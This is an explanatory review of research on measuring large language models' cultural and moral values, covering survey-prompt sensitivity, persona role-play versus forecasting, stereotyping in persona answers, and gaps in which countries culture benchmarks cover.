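Khan and colleagues show that adding one answer option can change a model's apparent preferences. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality, based on its choices between outcomes such as saving people in one country or another. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs, in both directions, asking GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one or the other. With four options that all expressed a preference, the model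 again favoured some countries. When they added "No preference" as a fifth, it chose that in every comparison.

They conclude that the ranking of countries came largely from how the question was asked. But the two results don't contradict each other. A person with a slight preference may also say "no preference" when allowed to, and the unequal pattern reappeared under a different scale and a different calculation. The evidence supports the claim that GPT-4o favoured some nationalities when it had to choose, but not the stronger claim that it holds a settled ranking of whose life is worth more.

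### Free answers instead of options

If options distort the answers, researchers could remove them. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) asked the ten map questions in four ways. Two versions gave the survey's options, in either their original or reversed order. The other two were open questions, one telling the model to take a clear stance and the other saying "Feel free to express yourself". They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1. Every prompt told the model to answer as a married, well-educated, middle-class man under 50 from Bangladesh, Germany or the United States. GPT-4o then matched each open answer to one of the survey's options, and its matches agreed with the researchers' in about 96% of the 200 cases they checked.

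They scored each model by how closely its answers matched the country's, with partial credit for near misses.

| Country and language | Original options | Reversed options | Open, must take a stance | Open, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, in English | 69% | 71% | 60% | 72% |
| Germany, in German | 63% | 71% | 72% | 79% |
| United States, in English | 59% | 55% | 69% | 67% |

*Averages over the five models, calculated from the scores that Kabir and colleagues give for each. Bangladesh is missing because its scores in the February 2025 version appear to contain a copying error.*

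Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align better when their answers aren't forced. The table shows this clearly for the United States and for Germany in German. For Germany in English, free answers scored only slightly higher than the original options, and open questions that required a stance scored lowest. The highest single score for Germany, 89% by DeepSeek-R1, came from the original options in English. Each score is based on only ten questions, so a few answers can change these comparisons.

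The open questions differed in wording as well as format. "How justifiable do you think abortion is?" became a request for an opinion on the statement "Abortion is always justifiable", which may bias the answer.

The evidence that order matters is easier to interpret. When the researchers reversed the options, GPT-4's score for the United States fell from 74% to 49%, although the questions asked the same things. (The paper also covers Hofstede's questionnaire, but many of those results depend on the unknown constants.)

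Free answers can also include views that the fixed options leave out. Between 5% and 7% of the open replies for Germany and the United States fitted no option, often because the model said that faith or abortion was a private matter. Kabir and colleagues suspect that this reflects the individualism of the two societies. Models often avoid such topics anyway, but every reply for Bangladesh fitted an option, which gives the idea some support.

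### Cover letters, clusters and steering

Khan and colleagues went beyond single survey questions in three further experiments, whose results are harder to interpret than the reversed scales.

For the first, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to reflect opposite ends of each of Hofstede's dimensions, for example one individualist and one collectivist version. The five models then rated 600 pairs. The researchers varied whether the model compared the two letters or rated each alone, whether it had to give reasons, how many points the scale had, and whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant. The ratings shifted by a statistically significant amount in 13 of the 24 combinations of change and dimension (p < 0.01). Asking for reasons had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term letters, by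 far the largest in the study, but only 0.015 on power distance.

Some of these changes were less trivial than the paper suggests. The hiring manager worked for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", while the applicant wanted a job that suited their "skills and career aspirations". Changing the role most affected long-term orientation, uncertainty avoidance and individualism, and a manager who cares about progress could reasonably favour a forward-looking letter. People also often judge two things differently when they see them side by side rather than one at a time. The effect of asking for reasons is more troubling, because the letters and the scale stayed the same.

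Another experiment tested whether a few of Hofstede's dimensions predict the rest. The models answered the VSM as people from 65 countries, and software grouped the countries with similar scores. Groups based on one or two dimensions agreed with groups based on all six barely better than chance. Khan and colleagues got much the same result with the published human scores, so the weak agreement isn't specific to the models. It counts against generalising from one dimension, but it isn't a flaw in the dimensions themselves, because six scales are useful only if each adds something that the others don't. Each model also answered for only 13 of the countries, so some of the groups may reflect differences between models.

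Finally, the researchers told the models to answer the 180 opinion questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. They measured how far the models' answers were from the countries' averages and divided this by how far the countries were from each other. The ratio was 6.14 with an ordinary instruction and 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions. The researchers concluded that people from other countries are better proxies for each other's preferences than the models are.

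However, as on the Inglehart-Welzel map, this comparison uses averages for people, and averages vary less than individual answers do. On the God question, the Egyptian average is 3.24 points from the American one. An American who chose 10 is 3.28 points from the American average, and one who chose 1 is 5.72 points away. These two groups make up 55% of the American sample, so by this measure most Americans represent their country less well than the average Egyptian answer does.

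By a rough calculation, the optimised prompt, with a ratio of 1.94, did about as well as a real person might. If countries have a standard deviation of 0.114 on a typical question, two of them differ by about 0.114 × √2, or 0.16. If we assume that people within a country have a standard deviation of 0.3, a little less than one step on the scale, a randomly chosen citizen would be about 0.3 from the national average. That citizen's ratio would be about 0.3 / 0.16, or 1.9.

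The ratio of 6.14 needs another explanation. Taken at face value, it would put the models about 0.16 × 6.14 = 0.98 from the human averages on a typical question, on a scale of length 1. Random guesses would be only about 0.4 away. Perhaps the ratio and the figure of 0.114 come from different calculations, or some scales were reversed. The paper does not give enough detail to determine the cause, so the ratio is weak evidence that steering fails.

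### People are inconsistent too

A model's answers can vary somewhat and still mean something, as people's do. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) notes that human replies change with the framing and order of questions, but adds that a model's answers should not change drastically when the meaning stays the same. It is unclear whether models react to such changes in the same way as people. Moore, Deshpande and Yang cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2 did not show a range of human response biases, while Libovický cites a later study that found models were sensitive in much the same way as people.

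In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions, four languages, and multiple-choice and open formats. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions, including paraphrases and translations, on more than 300 topics such as euthanasia and women's rights. Most questions had two options, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. The researchers also put the American questions to 165 people. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the people, or more consistent. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and about 0.46 is a complete reversal, answers to related questions scored 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3 70B.

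Like people, the chat models were steadier on some topics than on others. Llama 3 scored about 0 on women's rights and 0.4 on euthanasia. The base version of Llama 3, which lacks the training that turns a model into a chat assistant, was steadier overall, at 0.12. Most of the smaller models favoured answer options in certain positions.

The comparison with people somewhat favours the models, because the researchers recorded a person's answer as yes or no but a model's as a set of probabilities. A person who can barely decide, and says yes to one paraphrase and no to another, counts as completely inconsistent. A model whose probability of yes drops from 55% to 45% also switches its answer, but its inconsistency score is close to zero.

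Still, the study is good evidence that large models don't answer at random, and it can be reconciled with the results from Khan and colleagues, who also tested large models. A model that moves from "very important" to "rather important" shifts by 0.33 on their scale but would still count as supportive in a test with two options. Another difference is that Moore and colleagues mostly changed the wording of the question, while Khan and colleagues changed the answer scale.

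Instability does more harm in model studies than in surveys of people for another reason. When a survey uses the same questionnaire everywhere, an order effect pushes every country's answers in roughly the same direction, so much of it cancels out when researchers compare countries. Reversing the options for a model moves only the model's answers, so the effect remains when researchers compare them with the human answers.

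### A lean, but not an exact position

The models' broad lean towards self-expression values is the finding that holds up best. Under neutral prompts, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including four Chinese ones, were in the self-expression half. Friendly and combative tones moved the models further in that direction on average. Some of the underlying answers stayed the same throughout; for example, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rated homosexuality as "always justifiable" under all 30 prompts.

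Tests of political opinion show a similar pattern. When Röttger and colleagues tried ten phrasings of one instruction, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the test's 62 statements and Mistral-7B on 14. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, moved its position on the test's political chart by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Yet both models stayed in the libertarian left quadrant under every phrasing. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by David Rozado in which models also leaned the same way politically across different questionnaires.

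Exact positions are less reliable. GPT-4o was 0.45 units from the average position that Tao and colleagues had reported for GPT models, which Nguyen and Ahmad reasonably count as a successful replication. But that is more than twice the 0.20 units that supposedly separate GPT-4o from Finland, so it means little which country is nearest. Rankings of models are unreliable for the same reason. GPT-4o, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-6B all scored between 3.28 and 3.66 on the self-expression axis, and a change of tone can move a model much farther than that. Large gaps are more reliable, so Gemma2-2B, at 0.88, is probably less inclined towards self-expression than GPT-4o-mini, at 6.05.

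Even the lean toward self-expression needs qualification. Nguyen and Ahmad don't report where a model that answered at random would land, so some of the noisier models may be on the self-expression side for reasons that have little to do with values. They also asked all their questions in English, so it's unclear whether the lean would persist if the models answered in Arabic.

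## What is measured when a model is told to answer as someone from a given country?

The lean towards self-expression values appeared in answers to English prompts that named no country. Many researchers also try to get answers typical of a particular country and compare them with that country's survey results. They do this in several ways, each of which tests something different.

### Four requests

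| Request | Example | What the answers could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the model's own answer | "How justifiable is divorce, from 1 to 10?" | The model's default |
| Ask in a country's language | The same question in Turkish | The effect of language on the default |
| Ask for role-play | "Answer as a person from Turkey." | How the model portrays Turkish people |
| Ask for a forecast | "How would a person from Turkey answer?" | What the model knows about Turkish opinion |

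A question asked without further instructions leaves open whether the model should answer as a person or as a machine. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that models switched between the two. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any. The researchers left these replies out of most of their analysis and relied on prompts that asked for the perspective of "a human".

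When a model is asked a survey question in another language, a change in its answers may come from the language itself or from how the question was translated. For example, the English version of the World Values Survey asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. The official Arabic version asks about sex outside marriage, and the German version asks about frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships.

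Role-play and forecasting are easy to confuse because both require the model to predict what people in a country think, but a forecast has a right answer, like a question in a knowledge test. A correct forecast doesn't show the model's own views, just as correctly predicting an election doesn't show how a pollster voted. A wrong forecast about Turkey also doesn't show that a model disagrees with Turkish people, since it may lack information about what they think.

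### Naming a culture or using its language

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn compared several of these requests. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they gave ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, 63 items from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey. They asked each item in 11 languages, each paired with one country or, for Arabic, with Egypt or the Arab countries as a group. First-language speakers checked the translations. They used four kinds of prompt and ran each 12 times, which produced 332,640 responses.

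The first measure of alignment is whether, for each question, the model's answers vary across the 11 countries as people's answers do. The second is whether, for each country, the model's answers vary across 23 World Values Survey questions as the answers of people there do.

| Prompt | Across countries, Hofstede's dimensions | Across countries, World Values Survey | Across questions, within each country |
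|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Local language, culture named | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| English, culture named | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

*Average correlations over the ten models. The unknown constants in Hofstede's scores don't affect the first column.*

Naming the culture helped more than using its language. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in English, and was worse on the first measure. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn suggest that models have better access to comparative knowledge about cultures in English. Translation could also explain part of the difference. The English prompts used the same wording for every country, while the others used 11 translations, and differences between those translations add variation unrelated to culture.

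Even when the prompt named a culture, the models' answers stayed closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Japan may be in this group only because Japanese answers resemble those of the other three countries. When English prompts asked for the perspective of an Indian person, the models' answers correlated at 0.20 with Indians' answers and 0.72 with Americans'. Egypt was a partial exception, since English prompts that asked for an Arab perspective moved the answers well away from the Dutch and German ones, though they ended up closer to Iran's (0.67) than to Egypt's (0.48). The Egyptian figure leaves out four questions about sex and sexuality that the survey did not ask in Egypt.

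An earlier study by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), used more detailed personas. According to Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, AlKhamissi's team gave four models descriptions covering region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and compared the models' answers in Arabic and English with survey results from Egypt and the United States. All four models' answers were closer to those of the American respondents, and prompting in the country's language did not consistently help. A method the researchers call "anthropological prompting" improved the match for people from underrepresented backgrounds and made it more even across social classes and education levels.

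In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether a model that is better at Danish, for example, is also better at representing Danes. They used Google's Gemma models and three generations of OpenAI models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying random people on a topic and to write the replies. They did not name a country, because real users seldom mention their nationality. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with the share in human surveys.

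Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched the local population better. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. These results show that language ability doesn't guarantee alignment, but each family has too few models to establish how the two are usually related. A model's consistency across repeated questions predicted alignment better than its language ability did. This is partly because random variation pulls correlations towards zero, so a more consistent model can get a higher alignment score without being any closer to the population's views.

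### Role-play and forecasting compared

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared role-play with forecasting directly. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, for 13 countries and in seven languages. They used four kinds of request: asking in the local language, asking for role-play, asking for a forecast, and telling the model what country the user was from. The last is closer to ordinary use than the others. This gave 21,008 responses, one for each combination of question, country, request and model.

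The scores below show how much closer each request brought the answers to the country's survey results, compared with the model's ordinary answers in English. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative score means the answers moved further away.

| Model | Local language only | User's country named | Role-play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
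| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three requests that named a country did about equally well. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, forecasting beat role-play in all 13 countries. (Gemini gave usable forecasts for only 79% of the questions, so its score rests on fewer answers.)

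The improvements are modest. Forecasting reduced the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and the survey results by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. The answers moved by 0.261 on average, so much of the movement did not bring them closer to the survey results.

However, no single answer can match everyone in a population that disagrees, so part of the remaining 0.270 comes from that disagreement rather than from model error. The most typical answer also scores best, and a model is more likely to give that answer when asked for a forecast. A model playing a Kenyan who disagrees with most other Kenyans would score lower even if the portrayal were realistic. These results show that the models forecast typical answers better than they role-play them, but they don't show that the role-play is unlike any real person.

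### Moving in the right direction

Telling a model to answer as someone from a given country can move its answers towards that country's and still leave them far away. Asseri and Asseri measured the movement and the remaining distance separately in their audit of JEV, which the company TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text, so researchers don't have to interpret its replies. They asked it the 24 questions in Hofstede's questionnaire with no persona, and also told it to answer as 12 Saudi personas and as 12 American personas that differed from the Saudi ones only in nationality. They did this in English and Arabic, with eight ways of phrasing the request and 30 repetitions of each prompt, which produced 288,000 answers.

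They then subtracted the American personas' scores from the Saudi ones, which removes the unknown constants, and compared the result with the difference between Hofstede's published scores for the two countries.

| Dimension | Published difference | JEV in English |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +55 | +36.8 |
| Individualism | −66 | −73.6 |
| Masculinity | −2 | +9.6 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +34 | +15.5 |
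| Long-term orientation | +10 | −33.0 |
| Indulgence | −16 | −43.2 |

Each column is a vector, or an arrow with a length and a direction. Suppose the arrow for the published difference points due north and is 100 metres long. In English, JEV's arrow starts at the same point and ends 87 metres north and 61 metres to the side. It covers 87% of the distance in the right direction, but by Pythagoras' theorem its tip is √(13² + 61²), or about 62 metres, from the tip of the published arrow. In Arabic, JEV's arrow ends 62 metres north and about 46 metres to the side, so the tips are about 60 metres apart. If JEV's answers did not differ between Saudis and Americans, its arrow would have no length and the gap would be 100 metres.

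In symbols, if **h** is the published difference and **d** is JEV's, the two measures are:

share = (**d** · **h**) / |**h**|²

discrepancy = |**d** − **h**| / |**h**|

The dot means multiplying the two numbers for each dimension and adding the six products. The bars mean an arrow's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The length of **h** is 94.3 points.

The discrepancy is mostly an error of direction. Even if JEV had kept its English direction and stopped at the best possible point, it would have been about 57 metres away. The biggest error was on long-term orientation, where JEV reversed the order of the two countries.

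The Saudi scores that JEV is compared with are uncertain too. Asseri and Asseri also used a second set, from research by Shihanah Almutairi and colleagues in 2021. With these scores, the gap between Saudi Arabia and the United States on indulgence is −54 instead of −16, so JEV's −43 no longer looks exaggerated. By the same formula, the two published versions of the Saudi-American difference diverge by about 59%, nearly the same as JEV's discrepancy. Different constants in the two sets of scores may explain part of that. Still, a discrepancy of 60% is weak evidence that JEV portrays Saudis badly, because two sets of scores based on real people disagree by about as much.

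The lower share in Arabic came mainly from the language of the questions. With the persona description in English, the share was about 30 percentage points lower when the questions were in Arabic than when they were in English. Changing the language of the description made little difference. The researchers used only one Arabic translation, so the cause could be its wording rather than Arabic in general.

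One of the eight designs asked JEV to forecast a described person's choice. This design gave the lowest discrepancy of the eight in English, 58%, but the lowest share in Arabic, 42%. The advantage of forecasting that Wedgwood and colleagues found may therefore not hold for every model and language.

Without a persona, JEV's answers were closer to its American personas' answers than to its Saudi personas', but they were unlike either. In English, they were about 61 points from the American average, while the two groups of personas were only 100 points apart.

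### Portraits and stereotypes

When a model answers as someone from a country, it may reproduce an outsider's idea of the place. Asked to answer as a Dutch person, Gemini 1.5 Pro described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Llama 3.1, answering as a Russian, sometimes began its answers with "Comrade".

Stereotypes can also affect a model's survey answers. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn report that only 25% of Japanese respondents put hard work among the most important qualities for children to learn, the lowest figure of the 11 countries. When the prompts were in Japanese and named no culture, the models chose hard work 51% of the time. When the prompts also asked for a Japanese perspective, the figure rose to 72%, even further from the Japanese respondents' answers.

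A roughly accurate stereotype raises the alignment score. Wedgwood and colleagues found the largest improvements on religion, gender roles and work, while trust in institutions and attitudes to democracy remained difficult. Countries have well-known reputations on the first three topics, so a model that relied only on those reputations might produce much the same pattern. A better score therefore does not rule out stereotyping.

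Adding details to a persona can introduce more stereotypes. Older Saudi personas in the JEV audit scored 88 points lower on masculinity than young ones, a bigger gap than any between the two nationalities. Asseri and Asseri call the age differences stereotyped, but their reference scores cover whole countries, so they cannot show how much older and younger Saudis differ. Details also weakened the effect of nationality. The share in English fell from 96% for personas with only a country to 85% for those that also had a gender and an age.

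### Can a model lose the ability to take another view?

When a model fails to answer like people from a named country, as many did in Khan and colleagues' steering test, its default view may be interfering, or it may be unable to produce the other view. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied how training affects both a model's default view and its ability to produce the other one. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, each towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options. During training, the researchers repeatedly tested which side the model chose by default and whether it could answer from either side when told to.

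The copies soon chose the trained side on almost every new question. With further training, they also became worse at following instructions to take the other side. In most of these failures, the model could no longer recognise which option expressed the view in the instruction. Training it only to recognise which view each option expressed restored much of the lost ability and left its default answers mostly unchanged. Some copies that no longer picked the opposing option could still write an argument for it, so multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how much ability a model has lost.

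The experiment shows that a model's default view and its ability to take another can change separately, so we can't learn about one by testing only the other. Dierking and colleagues do not present these copies as typical of commercial models, whose training combines many goals.

### Should a model match a user's country?

Whether a high alignment score is desirable depends on the request. If someone asks how Turkish people would answer a question, an accurate answer matches Turkish opinion. If someone asks for a Turkish persona, the answers should at least resemble those of some Turkish people. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn treat closeness to a country as the goal only when the prompt asks for that country's perspective. Ordinary use is harder to judge, such as when a person in Ankara asks for advice about a divorce without saying whose values should guide the reply.

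Some people would want the model to lean towards the majority values of the user's country. Every model has some default, and the current ones are already closer to the values of some countries than others. A local default would probably suit more users, and it would give foreign companies less influence over what people come to see as normal.

Some researchers score a model by whether it gives a country's most common answer to a survey question. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3 8B to align with 18 countries and used that answer as the target. For the question about God, the American target would be 10, although about six in ten Americans gave a different answer.

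A user's views can also differ from those of the majority in their country. A gay man in a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality would be badly served by advice that assumes he shares their view. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. That is a good reason to adapt to what users say about themselves, but someone's country reveals much less about their values than the fact that they are vegan.

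A second view is that the model should represent the range of opinion. Rystrøm and colleagues define cultural alignment this way, noting that some Danes oppose abortion, though the topic is much less contentious in Denmark than in the United States. This keeps minority views visible and leaves the judgement to the user. Dierking and colleagues propose a training method in which developers decide how often each perspective should appear across a model's replies. However, someone still has to choose those shares, and each user might see only one perspective, chosen by chance. Presenting several views in every reply would avoid this, but it would make settled questions look open. For example, many people would not want a model to present beating children as one reasonable option among several, although Brazilians on average rated its justifiability at 4.4 out of 10.

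The third option is for the model to take the same stance everywhere. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn note the argument that the same question should get the same answer in every language, so that users know what to expect. This also lowers the risk of stereotyping people, because the model doesn't have to infer their values from their language or location. Anyone who thinks a practice is wrong everywhere also has a reason to want a uniform answer.

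It is hard to decide which stance a model should take. If developers only made today's default answers consistent, they would spread values close to those of a few rich, secular countries. For example, the models' average rating for the justifiability of homosexuality was 8.7 out of 10, while the average among people in the countries where the survey included the question was 4.6. People who agree with the models' answer may see no problem in spreading it, but people who reject it will see a foreign value imposed on them. A model could instead decline to take sides on contested questions, but people in different countries also disagree about which questions are contested.

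## Which cultures do these tests cover, and whom do they leave out?

A researcher can compare a model's answers with a country's only if someone has already questioned people there. None of the tests and surveys described so far covers much more than half of the United Nations' 193 member states.

### How many countries do the tests cover?

| Test or dataset | Countries and regions | Languages |
|---|---|---|
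| CulturalBench | 45 | English |
| BLEnD | 16 | 13 |
| NormAd | 75 | English |
| CultureScope | China and Spanish-speaking countries | Chinese and Spanish |
| Hofstede's published scores | More than 100 | About 20 translations of the questionnaire |
| World Values Survey and European Values Study, 2017 to 2022 | 92 | National translations |

The value data cover more countries than the knowledge tests, but the totals shrink when a study needs complete data. Khan and colleagues needed scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions, which left 65 countries, and their opinion questions had answers from only 15 countries. The ten-question map covers 107 countries and territories, but only 88 have data for all ten questions. Geert Hofstede BV tracks newer scores from other researchers, but its main list excludes those it cannot confidently combine with the older data.

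Coverage is also uneven. BLEnD includes three places in Africa (Algeria, Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria), one in Latin America (Mexico), and none in South America or Oceania. Value surveys have long covered sub-Saharan Africa poorly. When Minkov and Hofstede used the World Values Survey to study national cultures there in 2012, they had data from seven countries, according to *National Culture and Africa Revisited* (van Pinxteren, 2019). The Afrobarometer survey covered 35 African countries in 2014 and 2015, but its questions are mainly about democracy and government.

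Europe can be overrepresented in survey data, which affects estimates of cultural difference. In *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) estimated how much opinions on various topics differ between countries, using 59 countries from the World Values Survey and then 88 after adding the European Values Study. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.60. Grouping people by town, region or world zone instead of by country changed the estimates much less (the correlations were above 0.92).

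### Why are some places missing?

Knowledge tests need people to write and check questions, and they are easier to find in some countries than in others. Chiu and colleagues found their checkers on Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks, and let each question writer contribute three to seven questions, depending on how many people from that place were available. Myung and colleagues could not find annotators on such websites for eight of BLEnD's 16 places, including Algeria, Ethiopia and South Korea, so they recruited five people directly for each. North Korea was even harder to cover, because not all of its annotators had lived there for more than half their lives, as the study usually required, and the researcher who inspected the data was South Korean.

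Even with enough annotators, a shared set of questions can suit some places better than others. Annotators for Northern Nigeria averaged 1.9 "I don't know" replies per question, compared with 0.4 in South Korea. Myung and colleagues think some questions were about sports or holidays that few people in certain places follow.

The rules that make annotators credible also exclude many migrants. CulturalBench selected checkers by nationality and by where they mainly lived before age 18, so a Turkish citizen who grew up in Germany fits neither the Turkish panel nor the German one. Under BLEnD's rule, a 40-year-old who left Ethiopia at 18 could not answer for Ethiopia. Excluding such people is sensible if the aim is to learn what people in Ethiopia do, but the scores then don't measure how well a model knows the customs of Ethiopians abroad.

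Value surveys avoid the shortage of online workers by sending interviewers to people's homes, which is slow and expensive. The last completed wave of the World Values Survey officially took five years. It covered only adults, so it left out teenagers, who also use chatbots.

Some gaps are deliberate, as when the World Values Survey left four questions about sex and sexuality out of its Egyptian questionnaire. One of the ten questions behind the map is about homosexuality, so a study that requires complete data has to drop any country where it wasn't asked. These are probably countries where many people disapprove of homosexuality and would give answers far from those of most models. Dropping them may make models look closer to world opinion than they are.

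Studies also leave people out when they use a language to represent a country. This works well for Danish and Japanese, because most of their speakers live in one country, but not for Kurdish, whose speakers live in several countries and are a minority in each. Such studies can also treat everyone in a country as a speaker of its main language.

### Can a test cover a country in name only?

A list of the countries a test covers does not show what its questions are about. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, found an extreme case in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. SimpleQA tests general knowledge rather than culture, but people use it to judge how much models know about the world. Of its 128 questions about Colombia, 117 are about when a municipality was founded. The researchers traced all 117 to a single contributor.

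One in every 37 questions in the test is about those founding dates. The rest of the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) has 234 questions, so Colombia accounts for 35% of the region's total. A model that had memorised the dates would score well on Colombia and somewhat better on the Global South as a whole, even if it knew little else about either.

The audit has weaker support for the broader claim in its abstract that checking any SimpleQA answer requires English-language archives. Every question got the middle score on the audit's three-point scale, which means that the sources are mainly English but alternatives exist. For example, the founding date of a Colombian town is surely available in Spanish.

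The same audit covered Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' replies. In a sample of 600 conversations, 76% of the prompts were in English, while English speakers make up about 26% of internet users. Arena's rankings therefore mostly reflect the preferences of people who write to chatbots in English.

Some national scores in the main culture tests rest on few questions and a narrow range of topics, though no known imbalance in these tests is as large as that in the Colombian dates. Chiu and colleagues let contributors choose their own topics, and 14 of the Italian questions, or 39%, were about food. That implies only about 36 questions for Italy, so one answer changes the Italian score by almost three percentage points. Chiu and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because it reveals what people in each place find distinctive. It also means that low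 scores for Italy and for Israel, where religion was the favourite topic, may reflect ignorance of different things.

### Six recurring faults

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi and colleagues checked each benchmark in their sample of 20 for six faults, though their table has 21 rows.

| Fault | Benchmarks marked |
|---|---|
| The data overrepresent Western, urban, male or digitally literate people | 20 |
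| A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Survey scales replace more complex moral judgements | 7 |
| A country stands for a culture | 6 |
| The most common answer counts as the group's view | 6 |
| Questions lack historical or social context | 4 |

Some benchmarks use coarse cultural categories. SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as the language of "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers who live elsewhere.

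The marks for the six faults are sometimes inconsistent. BLEnD is marked for treating countries as cultures, while CulturalBench and NormAd are not, although both tie every item to a country or region. BLEnD also includes West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria, which are parts of countries. NormAd is marked for relying on majority votes, but its rules came from a reference work. CulturalBench is not marked for this, although it discards any question on which fewer than four of five people agree. The list of faults is therefore more useful for examining a benchmark than for counting how many benchmarks have each problem.

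Many researchers know about these limits. Of the 57 papers that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, 40% acknowledged covering only a few cultures, and 28% mentioned variation within the groups they studied.

### How closely do values follow national borders?

A country is a good proxy for culture if its people share values that people elsewhere do not. Researchers can measure this by splitting the variation in people's answers into two parts:

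country's share = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

The share would be 100% if countries differed but everyone within each country gave the same answer, and 0% if every country had the same average.

The share is very small for the kind of values Hofstede studied. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) reports that Hofstede himself estimated it at 4.2%. A later recalculation of the same data gave 2% to 4%, and a review of research on individualism and collectivism gave 1.2%.

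The share is larger for some other topics. Across 243 items in the World Values Survey, Palikot and colleagues found averages of 31% for sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 13% for the economy and 9% for science and technology. The share stayed below 50% even for the items on which countries differed most. Three of the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map are about God, homosexuality and abortion, so the map draws heavily on the topics that separate countries most. It probably exaggerates how much nationality matters for values in general.

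Defenders of national scores reply that these figures measure the wrong thing. In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue that culture is a property of groups, so researchers should average out individual differences before looking for it. When they averaged World Values Survey answers by town or region, the country each place was in explained most of the remaining variation. Ethnic, religious and language groups explained very little more.

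Averaging can produce a result like this even when individuals differ a great deal. Suppose that country accounts for 10 of the 100 units of variance in individuals' answers, and that all towns within a country have the same underlying average. If researchers average the answers of 100 people in each town, the variance within countries falls from 90 units to 0.9, while the variance between countries stays at 10. Country then accounts for 10 / 10.9, or 92%, of the variance between towns.

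Both figures are correct. The 92% measures how well nationality predicts a town's average, and the 10% measures how well it predicts one person's answer. Averages are reasonable for describing national differences, but a chatbot talks to individuals, so the 10% is the relevant figure for deciding what a model may assume about a user.

### What happens when borders cut across groups?

Africa is a hard test of the idea that nations have distinct cultures, because colonial powers drew many of its borders with little regard for the people who lived there. Minkov and Hofstede (2012) used software to group 64 administrative regions in seven African countries by the similarity of their answers. The software placed 58 of the regions (91%) with others from the same country.

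Van Pinxteren points out that regional averages can hide ethnic differences. If two ethnic groups live in the same proportions in both halves of a country, each half will have the national average, however much the groups disagree. He therefore repeated the exercise with ethnic and language groups, using Afrobarometer data. Of 187 such groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries, 126 (67%) clustered with others from their country. In the five countries covered by both studies, 87% of regions clustered with others from their country, compared with 63% of ethnic and language groups.

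The result varied greatly by country. All nine groups in Botswana formed a single cluster, while Uganda's 14 groups fell into nine clusters, none with more than three groups. A national average is therefore much less useful for describing Ugandans than it may be for describing people in Botswana.

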